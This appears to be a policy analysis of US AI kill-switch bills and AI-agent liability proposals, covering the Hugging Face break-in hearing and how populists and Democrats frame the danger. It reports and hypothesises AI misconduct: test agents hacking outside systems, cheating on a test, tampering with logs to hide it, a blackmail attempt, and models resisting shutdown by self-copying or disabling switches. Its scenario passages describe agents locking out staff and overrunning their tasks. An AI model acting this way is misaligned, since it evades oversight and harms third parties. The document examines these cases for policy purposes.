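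It is unclear whether the bill would have covered either of them. The OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face to get answer sheets during a test of its hacking skills, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*, and the bill excludes incidents that occur in structured testing. The government could argue that the bill describes red-teaming as testing in "a controlled environment", and that a model has left that environment once it breaks into another company. But the exclusion also covers "other structured testing", which the bill does not define, so OpenAI could argue that it still applies.

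Leaving tests out makes sense because a company that had to tell Homeland Security about every result like Claude's blackmail attempt might run fewer experiments. The sponsors could keep the exclusion but end it as soon as a system affects any computer outside the test.

The Anthropic case is harder to fit because Mythos 5 and Fable 5 alarmed officials with their potential usefulness to hackers, and a dangerous ability is not a covered incident. The announcement describes a power to shut down a system that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the text requires the Secretary to find that an incident "has occurred". If a new model were excellent at designing pathogens but did not deceive or disobey its operators, the Secretary would have to wait until someone used that ability.

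The bill offers a remedy for the worry Moran raised at the China committee's hearing in June 2025. He still thinks AI should keep advancing. "Stewardship means making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build," he said in the announcement.

### Kennedy asks, Paul objects

On September 16, 2026, eight days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Kennedy asked the Senate for unanimous consent to pass his bill. He said that any advanced AI model sold in the United States "has got to have a kill switch", according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). He added that the companies, not the federal government, would be responsible for using it.

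Kennedy was worried about *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI system improves itself and the improved version does so again. He said that in the worst case, a model could operate beyond effective human control.

Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, which was enough to stop the bill. He said Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements, and warned that an open-ended duty could apply to search engines and medical software. He asked whether doctors would have to "build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis". Paul proposed a bipartisan committee instead, to study the risks of superintelligent AI and safeguards against them. Kennedy turned it down because another study could delay action further.

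Paul told reporters that regulating a whole industry in a single day on the floor would be "crazy", according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI ‘kill switch’* (2026). He was right about the procedure, because most senators can hardly have had time to read the bill. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, had reported Kennedy's plan to introduce it just the day before. Kennedy probably did not expect to succeed, since he told Fox News that there was "no appetite in my caucus" to do anything.

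Kennedy had reason to be impatient with studies, though. Fox News recalled that Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, had brought lawmakers and technology executives together three years earlier to sketch a plan for AI, and Congress had passed no guardrails since. Stanciuc reported that Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, said that week that Congress never acts "until we have a holy heck moment". Waiting for a disaster would be worse here than with most laws, because a kill switch has to exist before the emergency.

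Even so, Kennedy might have done better to accept the committee and ask for a deadline of, say, 90 days. His bill was not going to pass that night, and Paul, one of the Senate's most consistent opponents of regulation, had just offered to help investigate superintelligence.

Kennedy's remedy also does not match his worry. A company would probably attempt recursive self-improvement on its own computers with an unreleased model, but the duty Kennedy described applies to models that companies sell. The House bill handles this case somewhat better. Once a company is large enough to have duties because of the products it sells, the rules appear to apply to all its very large systems, including unreleased ones, if the trouble happens outside a test.

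| | Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act | Lieu–Moran AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | "Advanced" models sold in the United States; reports of the Senate exchange give no technical threshold | Systems that took over $100 million of computing to develop, run by companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology |
| Who decides on a shutdown | The company | The company or the Secretary of Homeland Security |
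| What triggers the duty | Selling the model | The company's size, for having a switch; a covered incident, for obeying an order |
| Penalty | None mentioned in reports of the exchange | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for disobeying an order |

### Search engines and prescriptions

Whether Paul's objection defeats Kennedy's bill depends on what "advanced" means. Kennedy can fairly say that nobody would call a drug-interaction checker advanced. But a court needs more than common usage to go on, because many ordinary products now contain an advanced model.

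The House bill has the definitions Paul asked for, which resolve most of his objection. A prescription checker that cost $2 million to train is far below the $100 million threshold. A hospital supplier that rents Claude to read prescriptions uses a model above the threshold, but the supplier has no duties unless it earns $500 million a year from the technology. The bill also exempts personal, academic and non-commercial use.

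Search engines are a better example for Paul. Google has built its Gemini models into its search engine and is large enough to have duties under the House bill. But it would need a switch only for the AI system, so it could turn off Gemini and leave people with the list of links they had before.

Paul still has reason to worry because the bill would require the Secretary to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year, without limiting how much they could change. Updates would be useful if efficient training makes dangerous models cheaper, a problem that the Hawley–Blumenthal bill leaves to Congress. But a future Secretary could also lower the threshold to $1 million, and then the prescription checker might need a shutdown switch after all. Congress could prevent this by setting a minimum threshold in the law.

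The other reason is that a shutdown affects everybody who depends on the model. If Homeland Security ordered Anthropic to turn Claude off, the hospital supplier's product would stop working, although the supplier had done nothing wrong. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised this concern for businesses generally. Under the bill, the Secretary would consider the risk to critical infrastructure when writing the rules, and whether to require backup systems. Doctors would need a plan for a shutdown, even though they would not have to build a kill switch themselves.

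### Who should hold the switch

Kennedy's design lets only the company use the switch, which addresses many conservatives' fear that federal officials will use AI safety as an excuse to control the technology. Under the House bill, by contrast, a hostile administration could pick a company it disliked, find a minor case of an agent exceeding its instructions, and order a suspension that took effect before any judge had seen it. The order would have to be proportionate, but the Secretary would be the first to decide what that meant.

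The House bill would leave federal officials with the powers they already have. The Commerce Department shut down two Anthropic models under an export law, without a kill-switch law. The bill gives companies more protection than the export law does, because it lists the incidents that justify an order, requires a report to Congress, and provides an appeal. It would protect them better if it also stopped officials from using unrelated laws to shut down models.

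The main drawback of company control is that the company has to act against its own interests. Suppose Anthropic's engineers thought there was a 5 percent chance that its best-selling model had begun to evade control. Turning it off might cost more than $100 million a day, and customers might move to OpenAI. The company would be tempted to keep investigating instead. OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training in the summer of 2026, which is some evidence that they would act. But pausing the training of a future product is much easier than withdrawing one that people are paying for.

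Leaving shutdown under company control also changes less than it seems to, since a developer can already turn off its own servers. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI made the best case for writing the duty into law anyway. He pointed out in a statement he gave Lieu's office that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful systems. If a company has let thousands of customers connect a model to their own systems, it might have no quick way to disconnect them in an emergency.

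Mark Beall, who had warned the China committee about superintelligence, argued there that a shutdown switch would be good for business. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," he said, and customers would trust developers who could stop their agents. He may be right about some customers, but if the commercial advantage were that large, companies would build the switch without a law. The law matters more for dangers to people who are not customers.

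Lieu's office also cited a poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed ability to shut down AI systems. Both bills require that ability, so the poll does not help in choosing between them.

A judge could decide instead. The company would control the switch, and Homeland Security would need an order from an on-call federal judge to make the company use it, much as police need a search warrant. This would delay a shutdown by a few hours, which might matter in an emergency. But it would answer much of the conservative objection without leaving the company free to wait.

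### Copies and problems nobody notices

A shutdown switch works only on computers its owner controls, so it would not stop a copy of the model running elsewhere. FindLaw doubted that anyone could shut down an uncontrollable system that had already escaped. Semafor noted that capable models may know they can be switched off and may resist by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and that developers have already caught models trying all three. The examples Lieu's office quoted came from controlled tests, so they show that models sometimes try to resist shutdown but are much weaker evidence that one would succeed outside a laboratory.

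This is a reason to use the switch early, which the House bill sensibly allows. The bill would count a system gaining access to its own weights as a loss of control, even before it had copied them, so the Secretary could step in while there was still only one copy. The largest models also need a lot of expensive hardware, so a copy would be hard to hide on a laptop. The hardware's owner can turn it off if they know what is running on it.

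Some developers release *open-weight* models, which anybody can download and run. Rep. Ted Lieu's office said the bill as written would not affect them, though it might later include them in an alert system. A developer cannot shut down a copy running on someone else's computer. A different kind of law could still require more testing before a company publishes the weights.

Unnoticed problems are probably more common than escaped copies. The House bill gives a company 15 days to report an incident after it "becomes aware" of it, so a company that watches its agents carefully will have more to report, while one that hardly looks may honestly report nothing. The bill makes concealment by an AI system a covered incident, but nobody will know to report it if the concealment works. A headline in The Express Tribune in September 2026 said that OpenAI's agents had probed Hugging Face for weaknesses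 two months before the major hack. If nobody at OpenAI noticed the probing, nobody would have known to use a kill switch during those two months.

The sponsors could fix part of this by requiring companies to monitor their agents and by letting outsiders report incidents directly to Homeland Security. Fifteen days is also far too long for an incident that could spread within hours, and the Frontier Act allows only 72 hours.

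A switch would still be useful, because most failures will presumably involve a system that has not copied itself and is not hiding very well. But it offers the least protection against a superintelligence, the danger that alarmed Kennedy most.

### An agent on rented servers in three countries

Suppose a shipping company in Ohio builds an AI agent to book freight. The agent's software runs on rented servers in Virginia, Germany and Singapore, and it sends every decision over the internet to a frontier model run by a large California developer. One night the agent starts renting extra servers with the shipping company's money. An employee tells it to stop, and it locks her out of the controls.

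As Kennedy describes his bill, the developer must have a kill switch because it sells an advanced model in the United States. If the shipping company calls in time, the developer can suspend the company's account. The software on the rented servers then loses its only connection to the model in California, so the agent stops in all three countries within minutes. If the developer hesitates, perhaps because it blames a fault in the customer's software, no official can overrule it.

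The House bill also requires the developer to be able to do this. If the developer refused, Homeland Security could step in, because the agent interfered with a shutdown instruction outside a test. An order to suspend one account would be proportionate, and every other customer could keep using the model. The shipping company would have no duties under the bill because it earns less than $500 million from AI. But the Secretary might not hear about the agent for two weeks unless the shipping company also called the government.

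If the agent obtained the model's weights and ran its own copies on the servers in Germany and Singapore, the developer could turn off its model in California, but Kennedy's switch would not stop the copies. Fining the developer $20 million a day under the House bill would not help, because the developer could not comply. The server owners could stop the copies, but the bill gives the Secretary no clear power over a firm that only rents out computers. It allows investigations abroad, but only "consistent with applicable law", so officials would still need help from Germany and Singapore.

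A better bill would extend emergency orders to American cloud companies, which own a large share of the world's rented servers, including many abroad. It would also require the government to agree in advance with other countries on emergency contacts who can be reached at any hour. Even then, any fines would go to the government, and the shipping company would still have to pay for the servers.

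## Liability for rogue AI agents: Hawley's hearing and proposed law

Josh Hawley thinks the company that made an AI agent should pay for the damage it does. Neither shutdown bill would compensate a business for damage done before somebody stopped the agent. In his office's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), he said that parents can sue the maker of a defective toy car that injures their child, and asked, "Why should AI be treated any differently?" He has written two proposals based on that idea, the first with Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, in September 2025, and the second with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, a year later.

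American courts developed product liability mainly for physical goods and have not settled how far it covers software. According to Reason (2025), two lawsuits over teenagers who took their own lives after growing attached to chatbots might clarify whether AI companies owe people a duty of care.

### Negligence, recklessness and strict liability

Suppose a hospital buys an AI agent to install software updates. One night the agent works out that the quickest way to finish is to shut down every computer in the building, and for two days doctors cannot see their patients' records. Whether the developer has to pay depends on the legal standard:

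- *Negligence* means that the developer did not take reasonable care. For example, it never tried the agent on a network that people were using.
- *Recklessness* means that the developer knew about a serious risk and went ahead anyway. Perhaps the agent shut down working computers in 3 of 100 tests, and the developer sold it without fixing the problem.
- *Strict liability* means that the developer pays even if it was careful. The hospital has to show that the agent caused the harm and, in most product cases, that the agent was defective.

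Recklessness is the hardest of these to prove, because the hospital needs evidence of what people at the developer actually knew. Negligence requires only that they should have known.

### The AI LEAD Act

Durbin and Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, S. 2937, on September 29, 2025, the same day as the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill. It would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers in federal court. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, a one-page summary, lists who could sue: the U.S. attorney general, a state attorney general, an individual, or a group of individuals in a class action. They could do so on four grounds, which the hospital case can illustrate:

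- defective design, if nothing in the agent limited which computers it could shut down
- failure to warn, if the developer knew about the problem and did not tell the hospital
- breach of an express warranty, if the developer had promised that the agent would leave working computers alone
- selling a product that was defective or unreasonably dangerous

The hospital itself would be liable to its patients under the bill only if it had substantially modified the agent or intentionally misused it.

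The bill leaves the choice of precautions to developers, which is an advantage over the testing bills and their computation thresholds. A developer knows its own system better than any official does, and if it expects to pay for accidents, it has a reason to look for precautions that work. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Adam Billen of the advocacy group Encode AI said Congress had made "a critical mistake" by shielding social media companies from lawsuits and should not repeat it with AI.

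According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and is meant as a minimum level of protection. The White House's March 2026 framework, by contrast, would have overridden state liability laws for AI developers.

Two other, less well-known provisions would require a foreign developer to name someone in the United States who could receive legal papers, and would bar it from deploying its systems there until it did, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary. That would help an American sue a Chinese company that sells a chatbot subscription. It would do much less about a Chinese model that anyone can download, because Americans could still get the model if the company ignored the rule.

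The other provision would apply the law to any suit filed after it took effect, even if the harm came earlier. This would help families who have already lost a child. But companies could fairly complain that they were being judged by rules that did not exist when they released their products, and the provision cannot change how careful they were then.

The AI LEAD Act was mainly a response to everyday harms. Durbin previewed it at a hearing where three parents testified about children whom chatbots had harmed, and neither sponsor mentioned loss of control when announcing it. Congress has not passed the bill. Hawley has had the most success with his party on child safety. His GUARD Act on children and chatbots passed the Judiciary Committee unanimously in April 2026, according to his office's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). When he returned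 to liability in September 2026, he talked about hacking.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers store and share code and AI models. Chris Painter, the president of Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, later described the incident to senators (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

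OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents to test how good they were at hacking. Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents worked out ways to cheat on the test, then spent days trying to hide this, partly by interfering with the logs of their actions. Painter called the attack on Hugging Face "just an offshoot" of that larger effort.

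OpenAI had seen a warning sign. It reported on August 26 that one of its teams had noticed in late May that an agent was using an unauthorized message board and going on the internet without permission. According to The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, OpenAI said it had not understood what this implied, and it resumed its hacking tests in July.

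Within days, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had got into the systems of three organizations during similar tests (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*).

Republicans outside Congress reacted quickly. On August 3, fifteen Republican state attorneys general (2026), including the one from Hawley's Missouri, wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. They accused the company of having "unleashed" an experimental model "without reasonable controls or oversight". Reasonable care is the legal standard in negligence cases, and state attorneys general can sue.

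Hawley wrote to Altman on September 9, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned, asking 16 questions and setting a deadline of October 1. Hawley could investigate without the Commerce Committee because he chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management. In the letter, he called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing to test and complained that its report on the incident had "redacted many important details", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*.

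The letter is also some of the best evidence that Hawley takes catastrophic risk seriously. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) quoted him saying that more experts were warning about "the existential risks of AI", and CyberScoop reported that he told Altman the investigation would also cover those warnings. But three weeks later he said he was unsure whether AI would cause human extinction, though he was more certain about the cyberattacks.

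### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On September 29, 2026, Hawley announced plans for a bill that, according to Roll Call, would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. The bill would also make clear that criminal penalties for hacking apply to AI companies and to people who use an agent to commit crimes. Two days later, he and Murphy named it the AI Agent Accountability Act.

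The senators had probably not introduced the bill by early October. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported that they had, but Hawley's own press release, carried by Targeted News Service, described the legislation only as "announced". On October 2, LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, still referred to "plans" to introduce it. The bill does not seem to have had a number or an official text at that point, so any account of its terms is provisional.

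The most detailed account appeared in Taiwan. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. It would apply different tests to the two groups:

- An operator, meaning whoever runs the agent, would be liable for knowingly running one that recklessly causes hacking damage.
- A developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and did not put reasonable safeguards in place.

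Both could face civil suits and criminal charges. The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could bring cases, including for attempts and conspiracies.

The test for developers in this account is negligence, although Hawley described the bill as about recklessness. The difference could decide a case like OpenAI's. If the company did not understand what its team saw in late May, it was not reckless in the legal sense, because it did not knowingly take the risk. It may well have been negligent, since a careful company would have found out why an agent was on the internet without permission before running the tests again.

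A recklessness standard would also reward companies for not investigating odd events, because a developer that investigates them creates a record of what it knew, while one that doesn't can claim ignorance. A "should have known" standard removes that advantage, so the sponsors should keep those words if they are in the draft.

But negligence is a low standard for criminal liability. Murphy said executives could go to prison, and American criminal law seldom imprisons people for carelessness unless somebody dies. The bill would be easier to defend if it used negligence for civil suits and reserved prison for people who knew about the danger.

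The second proposal covers some cases that the AI LEAD Act probably does not. Product liability usually applies to things a company has sold or supplied to somebody, but OpenAI's agents were in an internal test when they attacked Hugging Face. "At the end of the day, they're a product," Hawley said of AI agents, though in July these were closer to a dangerous experiment. That distinction would matter much less under the new bill, because OpenAI was both the developer and the operator.

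### The hearing of September 30

The day after Hawley announced the plan, his subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Altman did not attend. Hawley said Altman had declined his invitation, while OpenAI said the invitation had arrived the previous Friday and that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. Five days is short notice for a chief executive, but others at OpenAI could have answered questions.

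Five witnesses did testify, and only one of them was a lawyer:

| Witness | Position | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Chris Painter | President of METR | More public disclosure of what frontier models can do and of incidents |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Chief executive of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems | Independent evaluators with employee-level access throughout development; better monitoring; keeping models' reasoning readable |
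| Paul Ohm | Law professor at Georgetown University | Strict liability for the worst harms; a right for victims to sue under the hacking law |
| Kurt Gaudette | Senior vice president of Dragos, which protects industrial control systems | Better sharing of information about attacks; one clear federal contact for utilities |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Executive director of the AI Futures Project and a former OpenAI researcher | Disclosure of incident logs and of how companies divide their computing power; less of it for AI that improves AI |

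Some testimony suggests liability could be harder to apply. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form people could not clearly understand. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn said. Researchers had seen an OpenAI model reason in a mixture of English and something else the year before. If nobody can read an agent's reasoning, a jury will find it harder to decide whether its developer should have foreseen the harm.

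Gaudette described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, that a person directed with an AI system's help. The system pointed the attacker toward the network that controls the plant and quickly tried thousands of passwords, but the attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. A bill about reckless design fits this kind of misuse less well, since the attacker is the obvious person to blame. A developer would be liable only if it had left out reasonable safeguards against that kind of help.

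The other Republicans mostly talked about competition with China. Joni Ernst of Iowa said, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Rick Scott of Florida said the Chinese Communist Party "wants to destroy our way of life". Ashley Moody, also of Florida, was more interested in fraud, harm to children and how companies report incidents. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, shared some of Ernst's worry. Gallego doubted that China's government, which controls its internet so tightly, would let rogue agents operate unchecked.

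Ernst's point is a reasonable answer to Kokotajlo, who wants to slow down. It answers Hawley less well, because neither of his liability bills would pause AI development. A company could build as fast as it liked if it was willing to pay for the damage. Liability could still put American companies at some disadvantage, since they have more assets in the United States for a court to seize than their Chinese rivals do.

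The hearing also came a day after AI executives visited Trump and signed safety commitments that the president called "morally binding" but that nobody can sue to enforce. Hawley objected that the companies had asked for an exemption from antitrust law, which would let rivals coordinate. He said they admit that their product is out of control and then add, "But we're not responsible for it."

### Hacking laws and intent

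A person who did what OpenAI's agents did would probably have committed a crime. Alston & Bird (2026), a law firm, wrote that a human who knowingly used an unknown flaw to enter another organization's systems would violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The firm considered an agent's case harder because the agent may just be pursuing its assigned goal by methods nobody authorized. The security expert Marcus Hutchins made the same point in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, saying that breaking into a website is a crime only if someone does it knowingly.

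The law already punishes someone who recklessly causes damage to a computer, but only if they broke into it intentionally. As far as anyone has shown, no person at OpenAI intended the break-in. A company can be guilty of a crime because of what its employees intended, but an AI agent is not an employee, and courts have no established way of deciding what a program intends.

Lawmakers can avoid that puzzle by asking instead whether the developer knew that its agents could hack and whether it took reasonable steps to contain them. Any frontier developer that tests for hacking ability knows whether its agents can hack, so most cases would depend on the second question. This focus on the developer is the best feature of the Hawley–Murphy proposal, at least as the Taiwanese report describes it.

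The sponsors would also need to change the part of the hacking law that lets some victims sue, because it expressly forbids suits over the negligent design of software. Otherwise, the first developer sued under it would cite that ban as a defense.

Civil suits need not depend on the hacking law. Ohm told the senators that ordinary state negligence and product-liability claims might already cover the OpenAI incident, as might laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. He still preferred a new statute, because otherwise "we are going to have a lot of confusing case law". An early test had begun the day before the hearing, when Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, an advocacy group, sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group is not seeking money, only a court order forbidding OpenAI's agents to enter other people's systems without permission. OpenAI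 called the suit "completely without merit".

Ohm's other proposed remedy was strict liability, which requires no proof of intent or fault, when an agent kills or injures someone or damages critical infrastructure. Hawley's statement at the hearing, "If you break it, you pay for it," fairly describes strict liability and goes further than the bill he had announced. Under strict liability, a patient in the hospital case who was injured because doctors could not see her records would not have to prove what the developer knew or how carefully it had tested.

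Strict liability has a practical justification, even though it sounds unfair to a careful developer. A court deciding on negligence can judge only the precautions it hears about, and outsiders know very little about how to contain an AI agent. Under strict liability, the developer pays whether or not it was careful, so it has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent, including ones no outsider would think of. It might also decide not to sell an agent to hospitals yet. Some useful agents would arrive late or not at all, and small firms would be affected most. Limiting strict liability to death, injury and critical infrastructure, as Ohm suggests, reduces these drawbacks.

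### Disasters too big to pay for

Liability works least well for the dangers that worry Coxon and Kokotajlo. Courts award damages after the harm, which is too late to compensate people who have died. Supporters reply that liability is meant to deter, since companies that expect to pay for harm will try to prevent it. Hawley made that argument for his bill. It is a good argument for hospital shutdowns and stolen data, but it fails when the damage far exceeds what the company could pay.

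For example, suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could spend $5 billion on a safeguard that lowers the chance of a disaster by one in a thousand. The disaster would kill a million people. American regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so the harm would be about $13 trillion, and the safeguard would be worth about $13 billion to society. But the developer can't lose more than the $1 trillion it has, so the safeguard is worth only $1 billion to its shareholders, and they would rather not buy it. Strict liability does not help here, because the developer would owe the money under any standard and be unable to pay it.

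If an AI system killed everybody, there would be nobody to sue and no court to hear the case.

Compulsory insurance would fix part of this. Insurers would inspect developers and charge the careless ones more, so companies would pay for risks before anything went wrong. American nuclear reactor operators already have to buy private insurance and, after a serious accident, contribute to a shared fund. Together these cover about $16 billion, and the law caps the operators' liability at that level. That would pay for a very bad cyberattack, but it is about 0.1% of the harm in the example. Insurers might also refuse to cover AI agents until there have been more accidents to learn from. Neither of Hawley's bills, as their sponsors have described them, requires insurance.

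Courts could instead make companies pay heavily for near misses. The break-in at Hugging Face probably cost Hugging Face very little compared with what OpenAI could afford, so ordinary damages would barely affect OpenAI. But the break-in showed that hundreds of agents could work together against their developer's wishes and hide it for days. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages in cases like this, based on how much worse the outcome could easily have been. A company would then pay for a catastrophic risk while it still had the money. However, juries would have to estimate the harm from a disaster that did not happen, and their estimates would vary enormously.

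The best argument for the criminal part of the Hawley–Murphy proposal is that the threat of prison does not depend on how much money a company has, and shareholders cannot take the punishment in an executive's place. The threat would deter only executives who expect that a prosecutor could prove what they knew.

Lawsuits also bring out information, which may be their most useful effect on catastrophic risk. Andy Kim of New Jersey, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried at the hearing that many incidents never become public. A company can redact its own report, as Hawley complained that OpenAI had done, and it can decline an invitation to testify, but refusing a court order to give its internal messages to the other side is much harder.

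People who never chose to use the product have the strongest claim to such a right. A hospital can negotiate a contract with its supplier or buy a different agent, but Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. On October 7 Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat behind the Frontier Act, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for such third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Hawley would be an obvious Republican sponsor for a similar Senate bill, though most Republicans at his hearing were closer to Trump's position than to his.

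## How Republican populists and Democrats describe the danger

Josh Hawley wrote his main AI bills with Democrats, but he usually describes the danger through *populist framing*, which presents AI risk as a conflict between ordinary people and a powerful elite, here the technology companies. Most Democrats who work on the subject prefer safety language, which describes AI as a hazardous product that experts have to test.

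A populist would describe OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face as a rich company gambling with other people's property and expecting to get away with it. Someone using safety language would say that the company's containment failed and that an independent evaluator should have checked it beforehand. Both descriptions are accurate, but they differ on who is to blame, what is under threat, who should have power over AI, and what to do.

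### Two senators on one bill

Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal described their testing bill on the same day, which allows a fair comparison. In the announcement from his office, Hawley said the risks of Big Tech's new technology were growing "unchecked and underreported". He added that Congress must not let national security, civil liberties and labor protections "take a back seat to AI". Blumenthal said AI companies had rushed out products that "often lack basic due diligence and testing". He wanted a federal body to look for threats to infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties.

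In these statements, both senators blame the companies, worry about jobs and civil liberties, and want federal testing. Only Blumenthal mentions that AI has benefits. Neither mentions superintelligence or loss of control, although the bill covers both.

Two politicians announcing a shared bill have good reason to sound alike. Hawley had sounded much more distinctive 25 days earlier, when speaking to a conservative audience.

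### Hawley's speech against transhumanism

On September 4, 2025, Hawley spoke in Washington at the National Conservatism Conference, a yearly meeting of the nationalist right. Later that day Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, sat next to Trump at another event, as WORLD's *The right’s looming war over AI* points out. Hawley had recently announced an investigation into Meta over its chatbots' interactions with children.

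Hawley's target was *transhumanism*, the aim of using technology to surpass human limits, including death. He began with Gilgamesh, the king in an ancient Mesopotamian epic who finds a plant that restores youth and then loses it. Hawley thinks technology executives are on the same quest. He quoted Julian Huxley, a biologist and eugenicist who promoted transhumanism in the 1950s, as saying that the universe is becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley took "a few of us" to mean an elite that despises ordinary people and wants to rule them. He argued that America depends on the worth and liberty of the common man, so "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist."

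Much of the speech was about work. Hawley said self-driving vehicles would put 3.5 million truckers out of work almost at once, and that factory, restaurant and bank workers would follow. He said a man who cannot work cannot support a wife or children, and so is not free. He also said that God gave Adam and Eve work to do, and argued that people with one God above them should let "no man or class of men" rule them.

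His remedies were more concrete:

- reserve most jobs for people, so that only humans drive vehicles, enter into contracts or advise on critical medical treatment
- give Americans property rights in their data and let them sue companies that misuse it, partly by repealing Section 230
- make companies report each time they replace a worker with a machine, have the government inspect frontier AI systems, and set strict standards for chatbots that talk to children
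- leave states free to regulate AI while Congress makes up its mind, as Marjorie Taylor Greene had also argued

Some of these proposals are drastic. A ban on self-driving trucks would save truckers' jobs, but it would also lead to more deaths if the trucks crash less often than human drivers do.

The speech is mostly about power. Hawley fears that AI will do exactly what its owners want. He predicts "a caste system of a new and cruel type", in which genetically modified people use AI to rule everyone else. A permanent ruling class would count as catastrophic misuse, but he spends far more time on lost jobs. He mentions superintelligence once, in a list of things the technologists are racing toward, and never considers that they might fail to control it, in which case both the "tech barons" and the truckers would lose power.

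Some conservatives thought Hawley was wrong to target transhumanism. The American Conservative called it "a fringe notion" that conservatives worry about more than it deserves. Hawley had a reply in his speech, where he said that AI fulfills transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe". That is a fair point, but it makes the ideology unnecessary to his argument, because a company that only wanted money would replace the same truckers and take the same risks.

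Hawley's populism also predates his campaign against AI. In *Senator Josh Hawley’s Speech at the National Conservatism Conference*, Hawley (2019) described a growing divide between cosmopolitan elites and the rest of America. He probably fitted AI into a story he had been telling for years, though he may well believe it.

*Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025), published by Josh Hawley's Senate office, excerpts his remarks on the common man, lost jobs, children and God. It omits his call to inspect frontier systems, the part of the speech that bears most directly on catastrophic risk. Three weeks later, Hawley introduced a bill to carry out those inspections. His bills are a better guide than his speeches to what he would do about a catastrophe.

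### Testing, standards and civil rights

Richard Blumenthal usually compares AI to social media. At a 2023 hearing, he said "We can't repeat the mistakes" Congress made with social media, when it delayed and disregarded the danger (*Blumenthal Delivers Opening Remarks at Senate Hearing on Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, from his Senate office). He also saw "enormous good" in AI, such as cures for diseases.

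Ted Lieu, the Democrat behind the House kill-switch bill, is similarly both alarmed by AI and in favor of it. In July 2026 he was "still freaked out by AI," as quoted in his House office's *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026), but he wanted Congress to balance guardrails against innovation. Both men think the technology is worth having and that the government has been too slow to make it safe.

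Among Democrats, Mark Kelly of Arizona suggested in 2025 that government agencies might red-team AI products before release and that leading AI companies should pay into a fund for retraining workers, Roll Call reported. Ed Markey of Massachusetts wrote an AI Civil Rights Act that would ban discriminatory algorithms and require tests for possible harms before deployment and every year afterward. Yvette Clarke of New York wanted large companies to assess how their algorithms affect decisions on things like jobs and housing.

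An evaluator under Markey's bill might check whether a program rejects too many Black mortgage applicants. That test could catch a serious injustice but would not show whether a model can help design a pathogen. Democrats therefore conflate everyday harms with catastrophe almost as much as Hawley does, often by using the word "testing" for both.

The phrase "civil liberties" in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill can be read just as broadly. When Hawley talked to Roll Call about rights, he had workers and property in mind. Democrats who found the White House's March 2026 framework too thin wanted privacy, transparency, recourse for consumers and civil rights, according to *Tech bull and bear cases AI framework*, a news article reposted by Ted Lieu's House office. The two senators could probably agree on the phrase because it covers both sets of concerns.

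A deeper problem with safety language is that a standard assumes somebody knows what a safe system looks like. Engineers know how to build a safe elevator, so an inspector can check one. But Evan Hubinger wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, so no inspector could certify one as safe. Tests can still show that a model is dangerous, but that helps only if somebody acts on the results. Populists are less likely to assume that the company can fix the problem, but they give officials little idea of what to measure.

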